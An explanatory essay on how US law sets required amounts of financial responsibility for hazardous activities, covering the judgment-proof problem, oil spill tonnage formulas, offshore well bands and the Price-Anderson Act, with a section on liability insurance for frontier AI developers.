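# How statutes set the amount of financial responsibility for hazardous activities, and which method could serve for frontier AI

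## What a financial responsibility requirement is and why its amount matters

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty to prove, before or while running an activity, that a stated sum (the required amount) is available to pay for harm. Nearly every US state imposes one on car owners, who meet it by buying insurance. American law applies the same idea to ships carrying oil, nuclear power stations, landfills, oil wells, mines and petrol stations with underground tanks. Regulators there often call it financial assurance or bonding. Statutes set the required amount in very different ways.

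Courts can already order a firm to pay for the harm it causes, but the firm can pay no more than it still owns when the order comes. A firm that has gone bankrupt or dissolved may pay nothing.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets and a plant with a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but the firm can lose only the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss is $0.5 million a year. Better valves would halve the chance of the accident and cost $1 million a year. They would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year, more than they cost, but would save the firm only $0.25 million, so it does not buy them.

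A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages deters it less. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out the model that most later work builds on. Its example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

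In the model, let x be the cost of the care a party takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, h the harm and y the party's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A party that must pay for every accident it causes instead minimises x + p(x)·min(y, h), because it can never pay more than y. Society should spend on care until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. A firm with $50 million in assets that could cause a $500 million loss stops earlier, when one more dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

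The liability rule affects how severe this problem is. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the valves cost $0.4 million. Under strict liability, the firm still refuses them, since they reduce its expected payment by only $0.25 million. Under negligence, if the law counts the valves as due care, the firm buys them because they eliminate its entire expected payment of $0.5 million. Shavell shows that this holds in general, and also that a party with little enough to lose will be careless under either rule.

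Voluntary insurance does not close the gap. A firm that bought full cover for the $500 million loss would spend nine-tenths of its premium on the $450 million that it would not have paid without insurance. In the model, a party that is indifferent to risk and owns less than the possible harm buys no cover, and a party that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a threshold. This is the basic argument for making cover compulsory.

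Judgment-proof firms are common. The economist James Boyd collected the American evidence in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), including an estimated 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks. Of 40 medium-sized municipal waste firms that the Environmental Protection Agency studied, 37 faced estimated assurance obligations larger than their net worth. Boyd stresses that much of the damage predated the rules then in force. He also describes firms that deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by paying out their earnings, sheltering assets overseas or dissolving before the harm comes to light.

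### Three figures that are easy to confuse

The possible loss is what an accident could cost everyone it affects, $500 million in the example. The limit of liability is the most the law makes a firm pay for one incident. A statute might set it at $200 million, or set no limit. The required amount is the sum the firm must prove it can pay, say $100 million.

With those numbers, and with the required amount held as insurance, the victims collect $100 million from the insurer. They have a legal claim to another $100 million, but the firm has only $50 million of its own to pay it. They have no legal claim to the remaining $300 million. They recover $150 million of a $500 million loss. Raising any one of the figures without the others may do little for them.

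Boyd notes that, in most fields, the required amount does not cap what a firm owes. A mining company that posts too small a bond still owes the full cost of restoring the land, as long as it still exists. Oil tankers and nuclear reactors were exceptions when he described the law in 2001, because their limit of liability was the same as the required amount. In his view, such caps make a firm's exposure more predictable, which makes insurance cheaper and easier to find, but they leave any cost above the cap with the victims or the public.

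One site can also have two required amounts. A landfill operator knows it will eventually have to cap and replant the site and can estimate the cost, but it can't be sure whether the site will contaminate a neighbour's well. In 1989 South Carolina's environmental regulator drafted terms for a hazardous waste landfill that would have required $30 million of insurance against injury and property damage, and a separate $114 million trust fund for cleanup, closure and restoration. Both amounts rose in 1992, and the landfill's owner and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, each challenged the final terms in court.

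### Forms of proof

Statutes usually let a firm choose how to prove that it can pay. The forms of proof differ in whose money is at risk, and therefore in who has a reason to watch the firm.

- Insurance puts the insurer's capital at stake. The insurer pays whether or not the firm is solvent, so it prices the policy by the danger of the activity and has reason to inspect. Exclusions in the small print can hollow the cover out, and so can a "claims-made" policy, which pays only for claims that reach the insurer while the policy runs.
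- A surety bond is a guarantee, often from an insurance company, that pays the regulator if the firm fails to meet its obligation. The surety can then recover the money from the firm, which still stands to lose its own assets. The price therefore follows the firm's chance of bankruptcy more than the hazard of the site. Boyd cites a government study from 1994 that put it at about 1% to 1.5% of the bond's face value.
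- A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the regulator in stated circumstances. The bank recovers from the firm afterwards and may ask for collateral in advance. Its attraction for the regulator is speed: the money comes first, and the argument over who was at fault comes later.
- The firm's own balance sheet counts as proof if the firm passes a test of net worth, working capital or credit rating. Only the firm's money is at stake, and no outsider is watching it. The US Coast Guard declined in 1996 to call this method ironclad, because a firm can run down its assets without the regulator noticing.
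- An industry pool puts every member's money at stake in every other member's accidents. Members may own an insurer together, or they may owe a retrospective premium, a payment that falls due only after an accident at one of them. Each then has some reason to care how safely its competitors operate.

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Unless outside capital backs it, a captive puts little more at stake than the firm's own balance sheet does.

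### What the amount is for

Legislators have several aims when they set a required amount, and for the plant with the possible $500 million loss, those aims can lead to very different amounts.

If the aim is to pay victims, the required amount should be $500 million. Boyd takes a broadly similar view. When costs could fall anywhere in a range, he would set the amount at the top, the "maximum realistic environmental cost", but he adds that regulators rarely know that figure.

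If the aim is to protect public funds, the amount need only match what the government would otherwise spend. Suppose the state would pay $120 million for the cleanup and private neighbours would bear the rest. A $120 million bond payable to the regulator would fully protect taxpayers but give the neighbours nothing. Such requirements often fail to achieve even this narrower aim. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* reports that many of the requirements meant to pay for restoring old energy sites in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom are failing, with serious implications for public funds.

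It is harder to set the amount based on deterrence. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, first considers a rule that accepts only a party's own assets as proof of financial responsibility, and finds that the best amount is always below the possible harm. A party whose assets nearly equal the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so society loses little by letting it carry out the activity, while excluding it can prevent a worthwhile activity.

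He then lets insurance count toward the requirement, which changes the best amount. Suppose an activity has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 100, whatever care people take, so the expected harm is 10. A third of potential participants would gain 15 from it and the rest would gain 5, so only the first group ought to take part. A rule that participants must own at least 50 deters those who would gain 5, since a person with 50 to lose expects to lose 5. But it also bars everyone who would gain 15 and owns less than 50. If the rule instead requires 100 and accepts insurance, at a premium of 10, anyone who owns 10 can take part, and only those who would gain 15 want to. The better requirement is twice as large but shuts out fewer of the people who ought to take part, so the amount and the form of proof have to be chosen together.

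The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends largely on whether insurers can observe what the insured party does. If the firm in the plant example must buy cover for the whole $500 million at a fair price, its premium is $5 million a year. An insurer that can check the valves charges $2.5 million once they are in, so the firm saves money by spending $1 million on them. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the policy pays for the accident, so the firm has less reason to fit the valves than it had with no insurance. In that case, Shavell finds, a plain asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance.

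His results on low required amounts come from a model of individuals who may be too poor to pay a premium. Firms can borrow against expected profits, and for them he concludes that requiring full coverage is desirable if insurers can observe care. He also finds that such requirements tend to do harm when the only people at risk are a firm's own customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one assumption, letting care reduce the size of the harm instead of its probability, and found that it can then be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether.

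Lawmakers who want to keep an activity affordable either set a lower amount or shift the cost to somebody else. When federal law made owners of underground petrol tanks prove they could pay for leaks, most states helped them comply by setting up guarantee funds financed by petrol taxes, which allowed small stations to stay open. But the tax was the same for sound and rusting tanks, so it gave owners no reason to replace the rusting ones. The cheap public cover also undercut private insurers who might have given owners that incentive.

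### Heavy-tailed losses

This assumes that someone can estimate the possible loss. Past accidents are a reasonable guide for some activities, but less so for those with heavy-tailed losses, where a few extreme cases can make up most of the total.

In a hypothetical record of 1,000 accidents, 990 cost $1 million each, nine cost $100 million each, and one costs $10 billion. The worst accident accounts for 84% of the harm. Someone who had seen only the other 999 would estimate the average cost at about $1.9 million, when it is $11.9 million. A required amount of $500 million per accident would exceed the cost of every accident but one, yet it would cover only about a fifth of the total.

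### Four methods, and why frontier AI developers now face the question

Legislators and regulators set the amount in several ways. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 bases the amount for a ship on its tonnage, a measure of size that is easy to check, instead of an estimate of the loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 starts with the insurance that a nuclear reactor's operator can buy, called the primary layer, and adds retrospective premiums, which are collected from the whole industry after an accident. Mining regulators estimate the cost of a defined job, restoring the land, and require a performance bond, which pays them if the miner fails to do it. For a commercial space launch, US officials model possible accidents and set the amount at the maximum probable loss, the largest loss that remains after excluding accidents less likely than a chosen probability.

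Lawmakers are deciding who should check the safety of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that an auditor who depends on the developer for repeat business will be lenient. He would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also pays for misjudging it. He adds that customers cannot be relied on to demand safety because much of the danger falls on outsiders.

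Whether these companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, his estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, and very plausible that several start-ups would go bankrupt. His figures are from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and growing fast. He thought Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money, if the liability did not deter investors.

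Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also doubts that a lack of assets to pay for harm is the main reason to expect too little care. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to overconfidence among founders. If he is right, raising the required amount alone would help victims more than it would change behaviour, and most of the gain in safety would have to come from an insurer that inspects the companies.

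No required amount would be enough for the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and says that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. He therefore designs his requirement to cover the insurable layer, the part of a possible loss that private capital can pay. For the rest, he relies on payments shared among developers, a government backstop, and punitive damages after near misses.

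## Amounts set by ship tonnage under the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under the Act, the owner and operator of a ship that spills oil in American waters must pay for the cleanup and for listed kinds of damage, such as lost profits and harm to natural resources. Both are strictly liable, and either may have to pay the whole bill.

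The Act also limits their liability, and for a ship that limit depends on tonnage. The owner or operator of almost any ship over 300 gross tons must prove in advance that it could pay up to the limit.

The shipowner usually finds a guarantor, often a specialised insurer, that promises to pay up to the required amount. The Coast Guard then issues a Certificate of Financial Responsibility, and it can detain or turn away a ship that lacks one. The guarantor is liable only up to the required amount, but the owner's liability is unlimited if the spill came from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. Many ships belong to companies that own nothing else, though, so an owner with unlimited liability may have little to pay with except the damaged ship.

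### The formula

Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed space, not its weight or cargo. For ships on international voyages, a 1969 convention sets it at V × (0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀V), where V is the enclosed volume in cubic metres. A ship with about 164,000 cubic metres of enclosed space measures 50,000 gross tons.

The limit of liability is the larger of a fixed minimum and the vessel's tonnage multiplied by a rate. The rates and minimums below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits of liability*. A tank vessel is a ship or barge that carries oil or similar liquids in bulk. A double hull has a second skin that keeps the cargo in if something pierces the outer one.

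| Vessel | Rate per gross ton | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hull tank vessel over 3,000 tons | $4,000 | $29,591,300 |
| Other tank vessel over 3,000 tons | $2,500 | $21,521,000 |
| Single-hull tank vessel of 3,000 tons or less | $4,000 | $8,070,400 |
| Other tank vessel of 3,000 tons or less | $2,500 | $5,380,300 |
| Any other vessel | $1,300 | $1,076,000 |

At $2,500 per ton, the amount for a 50,000-ton double-hull tanker is $125 million. This is far above the minimum, so the owner must prove financial responsibility for that amount.

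At the same rate, the required amount for a 5,000-ton double-hull barge would be only $12.5 million, so the minimum of $21,521,000 applies.

The per-ton calculation gives $260,000 for a 200-ton fishing vessel, so its liability limit is the minimum for its class, $1,076,000. But because the vessel is under 300 tons, its owner normally does not have to prove the ability to pay. If the vessel spills oil, the owner can owe up to $1,076,000 and may not have the money.

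Because of the minimums, the limit does not always rise with tonnage. Every double-hull tank vessel over 3,000 tons and up to about 8,600 has the same limit, $21.5 million. A double-hull barge of exactly 3,000 tons has a limit of $7.5 million, so one more ton nearly triples it. This gives an owner ordering a new barge a reason to stop at 3,000 tons that has little to do with the danger of a spill.

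The total on a certificate is somewhat higher than these figures because the Superfund law of 1980, which covers hazardous substances, requires an additional amount. At $300 a ton, that adds $15 million for the 50,000-ton tanker.

### The case for tonnage

A ship's tonnage is easier to determine than the loss a spill would cause. A tanker may carry heavy crude to Louisiana in spring and petrol to Maine in autumn, and a spill on each trip would cost a different amount. To estimate the loss, somebody would have to model the currents, fisheries and cleanup for every route, and the shipowner and the regulator would then argue about the model. Tonnage does not change between voyages. A surveyor calculates it from the ship's dimensions, and owners and governments need it anyway because port fees and safety rules depend on it.

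Hull type takes a little more checking. When the Coast Guard revised its rules in the Federal Register (2008), one commenter asked how the agency would know whether a ship had one hull or two, and how it would treat a supertanker converted to carry dry cargo. The Coast Guard answered that it could consult inspection certificates, the records of shipowners' insurers, and surveys by classification societies, private bodies that certify ships' construction. The same revision ended the requirement to carry a paper certificate on board, because officials could by then look up each ship electronically.

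Another commenter proposed an even simpler rule, that every ship post a $5 million bond. The Coast Guard replied that it had no power to require such a bond, and that the limits for tank vessels and most large ocean-going ships were already higher. A flat amount would also have been a heavy burden for the owner of a small coaster but trivial for the owner of a supertanker.

Tonnage is also somewhat related to the harm, because a ship can't spill more oil than it holds and a bigger ship generally holds more. Since 2006 the formula has also taken account of whether a tanker has a single or double hull, which is almost as easy to check as size. The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker would have to prove $200 million if it had a single hull, compared with $125 million if it had a double hull. The owner of the single-hulled tanker would therefore pay for an extra $75 million of cover each year until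 it bought a double-hulled ship.

Guarantors also benefit, because they know their largest possible loss before they sign. Even so, the main shipowners' insurers refused to act as guarantors in 1994.

The government looks more closely at deepwater ports, the offshore terminals where large tankers unload. The standard limit is $725.7 million, but the Act allows a different limit for a particular port after a study, such as the $110.3 million limit for the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port. Studying a handful of ports is practical, but studying every ship that calls at an American harbour would take much more work, and the results would go out of date whenever a ship changed its route or cargo.

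### From $1,200 a ton to $2,500

Congress originally set the rate at $1,200 per gross ton for every tank vessel and $600 for other ships. The Exxon Valdez, whose spill prompted the Act, measured about 95,000 gross tons, so the new formula would have limited its owner's liability to about $114 million. That is far less than the cleanup bill, which Exxon put at about $2.1 billion.

The rates have risen five times since:

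| Year of change | Single-hull tank vessels | Double-hull tank vessels | Other vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 2006 | $3,000 | $1,900 | $950 |
| 2009 | $3,200 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | $3,500 | $2,200 | $1,100 |
| 2019 | $3,700 | $2,300 | $1,200 |
| 2022 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,300 |

The Act tells the president to adjust the liability limits for significant inflation at least every three years. These adjustments are meant to keep financial risk from moving from polluters to a public fund as the limits lose real value, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which regulates offshore oil leases (BOEM, 2023). But after the 2006 increase, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no administration had ever made an inflation adjustment (FreightWaves, *GAO recommends Coast Guard adjust oil spill cleanup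 liability limit*).

For double-hull tankers and ordinary ships, the 2006 increase did little more than catch up with inflation. Consumer prices had risen by about 54% since 1990, so $1,200 in 1990 was equivalent to about $1,850 in 2006, and $600 to about $925. Only single-hull tank vessels faced a large real increase, and the 1990 Act was already phasing them out.

The increase also left the required amount below the limit of liability for two years. The higher limits for tank vessels took effect in October 2006, but the Coast Guard kept the required amounts at the old levels until it could write a new rule, which took effect in October 2008. In between, the owner of a 50,000-ton double-hull tanker could owe $95 million but had to prove the ability to pay only $60 million. The 2008 rule prevented another gap by defining the required amount as the current limit.

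Inflation adjustments then became more regular. The Coast Guard made the first in 2009 and confirmed it in *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2010). It issued further rules under the same title in November 2015, August 2019 and December 2022. The latest figures took effect on 23 March 2023, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Coast Guard increases OPA 90 maximum Liability Limits* (2023).

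The Coast Guard appears not to have adjusted the rates since. In May 2026 it still listed $2,500 a ton as the current rate for double-hull barges, although three years had passed since the last change took effect. Prices were about 2.4 times as high in 2024 as in 1990, so the original $1,200 a ton would be about $2,880 in 2024 dollars. In real terms, a large double-hull tanker now has a lower limit than Congress set in 1990.

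### What large spills have cost

In its May 2026 report, the Coast Guard counted 97 vessel spills that had cost more than the limits of liability. Together they cost about $2.9 billion, and 68.3% of that was above the limits. On average, each spill cost about $30 million, of which about $9.5 million was within the limit.

The list includes only spills that cost more than the limit, so it can't show how often the limit was high enough. The limit is usually high enough. The Government Accountability Office had earlier examined 51 spills that each cost more than $1 million, and they made up about 2% of all vessel spills in 16 years. A typical spill from a typical ship costs far less than the limit. Setting the amount by tonnage has therefore worked well for making sure that ordinary spills get cleaned up but, judging by the 2026 figures, poorly for covering the worst ones.

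The auditors explained that the cost of a cleanup depends on where the oil goes, the time of year and the type of oil, and tonnage measures none of these. They said a spill in a remote place also costs more because crews and equipment have to travel there.

In November 2004 the tanker Athos I struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River near Philadelphia and spilled about 264,000 gallons of heavy crude. The ship was about two-fifths the size of the Exxon Valdez and lost about a fortieth as much oil. The 1990 rate limited its owner's liability to about $45 million. The public fund repaid the owner another $88 million, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *CITGO Asphalt Refining Co. v. Frescati Shipping Co.* (2020). Congress raised the rates in 2006 in the Delaware River Protection Act. The new rate of $3,000 a ton for tankers without a full double hull would have set the limit for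 the Athos I at about $114 million, still less than the cleanup cost.

The Coast Guard also calculated, for each type of vessel, the rate per ton that would set the limits high enough for owners to bear half the costs of these spills. For double-hull barges, that rate was $15,700, more than six times the current $2,500.

Suppose that three barges of 5,000 tons each have spills that cost $15 million, $40 million and $200 million, and ignore the minimum. The total is $255 million, so the owners should pay half, or $127.5 million. A rate of $14,500 a ton gives each barge a limit of $72.5 million. The owners then pay for the two smaller spills in full and $72.5 million of the largest, which adds up to $127.5 million.

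Without the $200 million spill, the other two together cost $55 million, and a rate of $2,750 splits that equally. If the largest spill had instead cost $400 million, the rate would have to be $34,500. The barges are the same size in every case, and the rate depends almost entirely on how much the worst spill cost. The Coast Guard's figure is based on actual spills, but if a few of them account for most of the cost, the next bad one could change the figure substantially. A size measure for AI developers would start without any such record.

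A higher rate would also be a crude correction because it would not vary with cargo or location. At $15,700 a ton, the owner of a 5,000-ton barge would have to prove financial responsibility for $78.5 million instead of $21.5 million, whether the barge carried diesel through an industrial canal or heavy fuel oil past a bird sanctuary. Some owners would pay for coverage they were unlikely to need, and half the cost of the large spills would still exceed the limits.

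Raising the minimum might work better. Part of the cost of a cleanup has little to do with the size of the vessel, since even a moderate spill requires boats, booms and crews. A limit that starts from zero and rises with each ton will therefore be too low for small vessels, and barges tend to be smaller than tankers. This fits the Government Accountability Office's finding that the limit for tank barges was still low compared with the average cost of a spill after the 2006 increase. But a higher minimum would be hardest for the smallest operators to meet, since they have the least money.

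### Offshore wells and Deepwater Horizon

Size is an even worse guide to the danger of an offshore well, because a modest rig can drill into a huge reservoir. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management therefore bases the required amount on the worst-case discharge, the most oil that a facility could release. Under part 553 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of a well estimates how much oil would escape in the first 24 hours of an uncontrolled flow and multiplies by four. In federal waters the result determines the required amount as follows:

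| Worst-case discharge | Required amount |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 and up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 and up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

This measure is closer to the harm than tonnage is, because it estimates the oil that could reach the water. It's also harder to check, since the flow from a well depends on rock that nobody has fully measured. The required amount is about $1,000 per barrel at the top of each of the first three bands. Above 105,000 barrels it stays at $150 million, so the amount is the same for a well that could release a million barrels as for one that could release 110,000.

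On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil flowed for 87 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that more than 100 million gallons (about 2.4 million barrels) spilled and that BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars.

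The largest required amount, $150 million, is about 0.2% of the $67 billion. Removing the ceiling would have helped only a little. At $1,000 a barrel, 2.4 million barrels would have required $2.4 billion, but the payments came to as much as $28,000 a barrel. Some of the $67 billion was penalties, which a required amount is not meant to cover, but subtracting them would still leave a large gap. The method of estimating volume also gave too small a figure, because it assumed the equivalent of four days' flow and the well ran for nearly three months.

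The legal limit on BP's liability did little to help the victims either. An offshore operator owed all removal costs but no more than $75 million in damages. BP said that it would pay more than the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. The victims collected because BP was one of the largest companies in the world. An operator with $2 billion in assets could have drilled the same well with the same $150 million in proof of financial responsibility, and most of the bill would have gone unpaid. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that a comparable spill by different parties could have different effects.

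The Bureau has since raised the cap on damages to about $134 million (BOEM 2014) and then to about $168 million in the 2023 rule. The largest required amount of financial responsibility is still $150 million, so the operator of the most dangerous well can owe more in damages than it has to prove it can pay, even without counting cleanup costs.

### The fund that pays the rest

Defenders of the limits can reply that victims can also turn to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund pays for federal cleanup work straight away, compensates people whose claims the responsible party has not met, and repays an owner who has spent more than its limit. Most of its money has come from a per-barrel tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, so the oil industry, and indirectly its customers, pay the costs above the owner's limit. On this view, the shipowner's required amount is only the first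 layer of coverage, and nobody should expect it to cover a disaster.

For ships, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is large enough to cover costs above the liability limits, at least for compensation. Those costs total about $2.0 billion for the Coast Guard's 97 spills. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than the government has recently spent from it.

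The fund can also pay only up to a limit, which is $1.5 billion for one incident. Congress raised it from $1 billion in legislation for the 2023 fiscal year, and at most $750 million of it can go to natural resource damage. If the 50,000-ton tanker had a $2 billion spill and the owner's liability limit applied, the owner would pay $125 million and the fund up to $1.5 billion, leaving at least $375 million unpaid. The fund could not cover a second Deepwater Horizon if the operator could not pay, because its entire balance is about a seventh of what BP and the others paid.

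The reply is much weaker on deterrence. The tax was 9 cents a barrel, so the tax on a cargo of 600,000 barrels was $54,000 whether the ship was new and well crewed or old and badly run. The state funds for leaking petrol tanks have the same flaw. Once the costs of a spill exceed the liability limit, the tanker's owner saves nothing by making the spill smaller. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service also decided that the tax did not apply to crude from oil sands, although the fund can pay to clean up a spill of it.

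The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirms that the oil spill tax ended on 31 December 2025 and stays off for 2026 unless Congress amends the law. The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. Oil companies continue to pay a separate 18 cents a barrel, which goes to the Superfund programme for contaminated land.

Before the lapse, the Congressional Research Service wrote that some people may think the tax unnecessary with $9.6 billion in the fund, while others may fear that one very large spill could threaten the fund even at that level. The case for letting the tax lapse is reasonable in the short run, because the fund still earns interest and is due to receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon penalty. But Congress also let the tax expire at the end of 1994 and at the end of 2018. The first time, it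 stayed off until 2006, and the fund's balance fell to $485 million.

In those years nobody adjusted the limits for inflation, so shipowners paid a smaller share of the cost of each large spill, while the industry paid nothing new into the fund that covered the rest. Once again in 2026, the tax is not being collected and the limits are falling behind inflation.

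## Amounts set by what insurers will sell: the Price-Anderson Act

The oil laws base the amount on something that can be measured or estimated, such as a ship's tonnage or a well's flow, but the Price-Anderson Act bases it on the insurance market. The operator of a large reactor must hold as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million for each site. After an accident, the owners of all large reactors would also owe retrospective premiums, which raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability for one accident at that total.

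The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the requirement. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies that dates from 1956, provides the insurance.

### The statutory test

For a reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* sets the primary layer at "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources". Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States exceeds that size. The words about cost and terms date from 1988, but the original Act already required the most coverage private insurers would offer.

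For smaller reactors, the NRC may require less than the market offers. It can consider the price of insurance and the reactor's purpose, type, size and location. Hazard can therefore only lower the required amount for a smaller reactor, and it does not affect the amount for a large one.

According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), Congress wanted in 1957 to ensure that money would be ready for the public after an accident and to remove a barrier to private companies, which feared enormous claims. It could pursue both aims without knowing what an accident would cost, which nobody knew. The country's first large civilian nuclear power station did not open until that December. In March, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had published a study that put the property damage from a severe accident at anything from $500,000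 to $7 billion, depending on the weather and how much radioactive material escaped.

With a range that wide, a required amount based on the expected loss would have been a guess. But the insurers could say how much they were willing to lose. They offered $60 million of cover, a very large amount at the time. Congress made that the required amount and added up to $500 million of government indemnity, a promise to pay claims above the insurance. It capped liability at the total, $560 million.

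The test is also unlikely to stop an activity by requiring more cover than anyone will sell, which can happen when a regulator sets the amount by formula. Congress later used a similar test to cap the insurance it requires for commercial space launches.

### How the amount changes

On 14 July 2023, American Nuclear Insurers wrote to the NRC that it would raise the maximum primary nuclear liability insurance it sells from $450 million to $500 million on 1 January 2024. The NRC published the new requirement that October in the Federal Register, in *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023), and the requirement took effect on the same day as the insurers' new limit.

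The NRC did not ask for public comment or prepare a regulatory analysis because it reasoned that the Act left it no discretion over the figure. Its explanation of the change does not discuss whether insurers would have sold $700 million of coverage at a higher price, or whether the operators would have found that price reasonable. In practice, then, the insurers' letter determined the amount.

The previous increase happened the same way. The pool wrote in June 2016 that its limit would rise from $375 million to $450 million at the start of 2017, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*, and the NRC changed its rule to match. The pool sends these letters when its member companies are ready to put up more money, not on a schedule.

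The amount has not changed since. The NRC amended the surrounding rules in March 2026, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* still set it at $500 million in August 2026.

The pool's history, in American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, lists the original $60 million and twelve increases. Consumer prices rose about elevenfold between 1957 and 2024, so the original amount would be about $670 million in 2024 dollars. The table shows the required primary layer in selected years, with inflation-adjusted figures rounded to the nearest $10 million.

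| Year | Primary layer | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $670 million |
| 1979 | $140 million | $600 million |
| 1989 | $200 million | $510 million |
| 2005 | $300 million | $480 million |
| 2016 | $375 million | $490 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $580 million |
| 2024 | $500 million | $500 million |

The current amount is about a quarter below the 1957 amount in real terms. Most of the decline came during the high inflation around 1980, and increases since then have roughly kept up with prices.

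Reactors also got bigger. Dresden 1 in Illinois, one of the first commercial plants, produced about 200 megawatts, while many reactors today produce more than 1,000 and hold more radioactive material. The primary layer covers a whole site, however many reactors stand on it, so the four reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia share one $500 million policy. The $500 million is also a single lifetime limit, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so money the pool pays for one accident is not available for the next.

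### Retrospective premiums

Congress extended the Act in 1975 and added the second layer, the retrospective premiums. The owners share any cost above the primary layer equally, up to $158,026,000 per reactor for one accident and $24,714,000 per reactor in one year.

With 95 reactors in the scheme, each owes the following, in millions of dollars, after an accident that costs the public L:

(L − 500) ÷ 95, up to a maximum of 158

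An accident costing $3 billion would leave $2.5 billion to share, or about $26 million per reactor. The owners would pay most of that in the first year and the rest in the second. Each reactor reaches its maximum once the accident costs about $15.5 billion. The NRC can then add a surcharge of up to 5%, about $7.9 million per reactor, if a court finds that claims may exceed the two layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the total:

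| Layer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on those premiums | $0.75 billion |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

The second layer makes up about 97% of the total. Its amount, unlike the primary layer's, does not depend on a letter from an insurer. Congress set the maximum at $95.8 million per reactor in 2005, and the NRC must adjust it for inflation every five years.

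At the yearly maximum, all 95 reactors together would pay about $2.3 billion a year, so paying in full would take more than six years. The Act lets the NRC ask Congress to advance the money, or borrow it from the Treasury with Congress's approval, and repay it from later premiums. No more than 15% of the money can be paid out until a federal court approves a plan for who gets paid first.

A reactor owner might be unable to pay its share, especially after an accident that frightens investors. So each owner must show the NRC every year that it can guarantee payment, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit or audited accounts showing enough cash flow. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and eventually end its licence. A company with 20 reactors could owe almost $500 million a year for six years. The NRC may let such a company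 defer part of the bill, with interest.

The incentive effect is harder to judge. Every owner has $158 million per reactor at stake in the safety of every other plant, but the share is the same for all 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident, however well each is run. If an operator with a single reactor could make a $5 billion accident $1 billion smaller, its own premium would fall by about $10.5 million, roughly a cent for each dollar of harm prevented. The operator would still have strong reasons to avoid accidents, because it would lose the plant and the income from it, but those reasons would exist without the Act.

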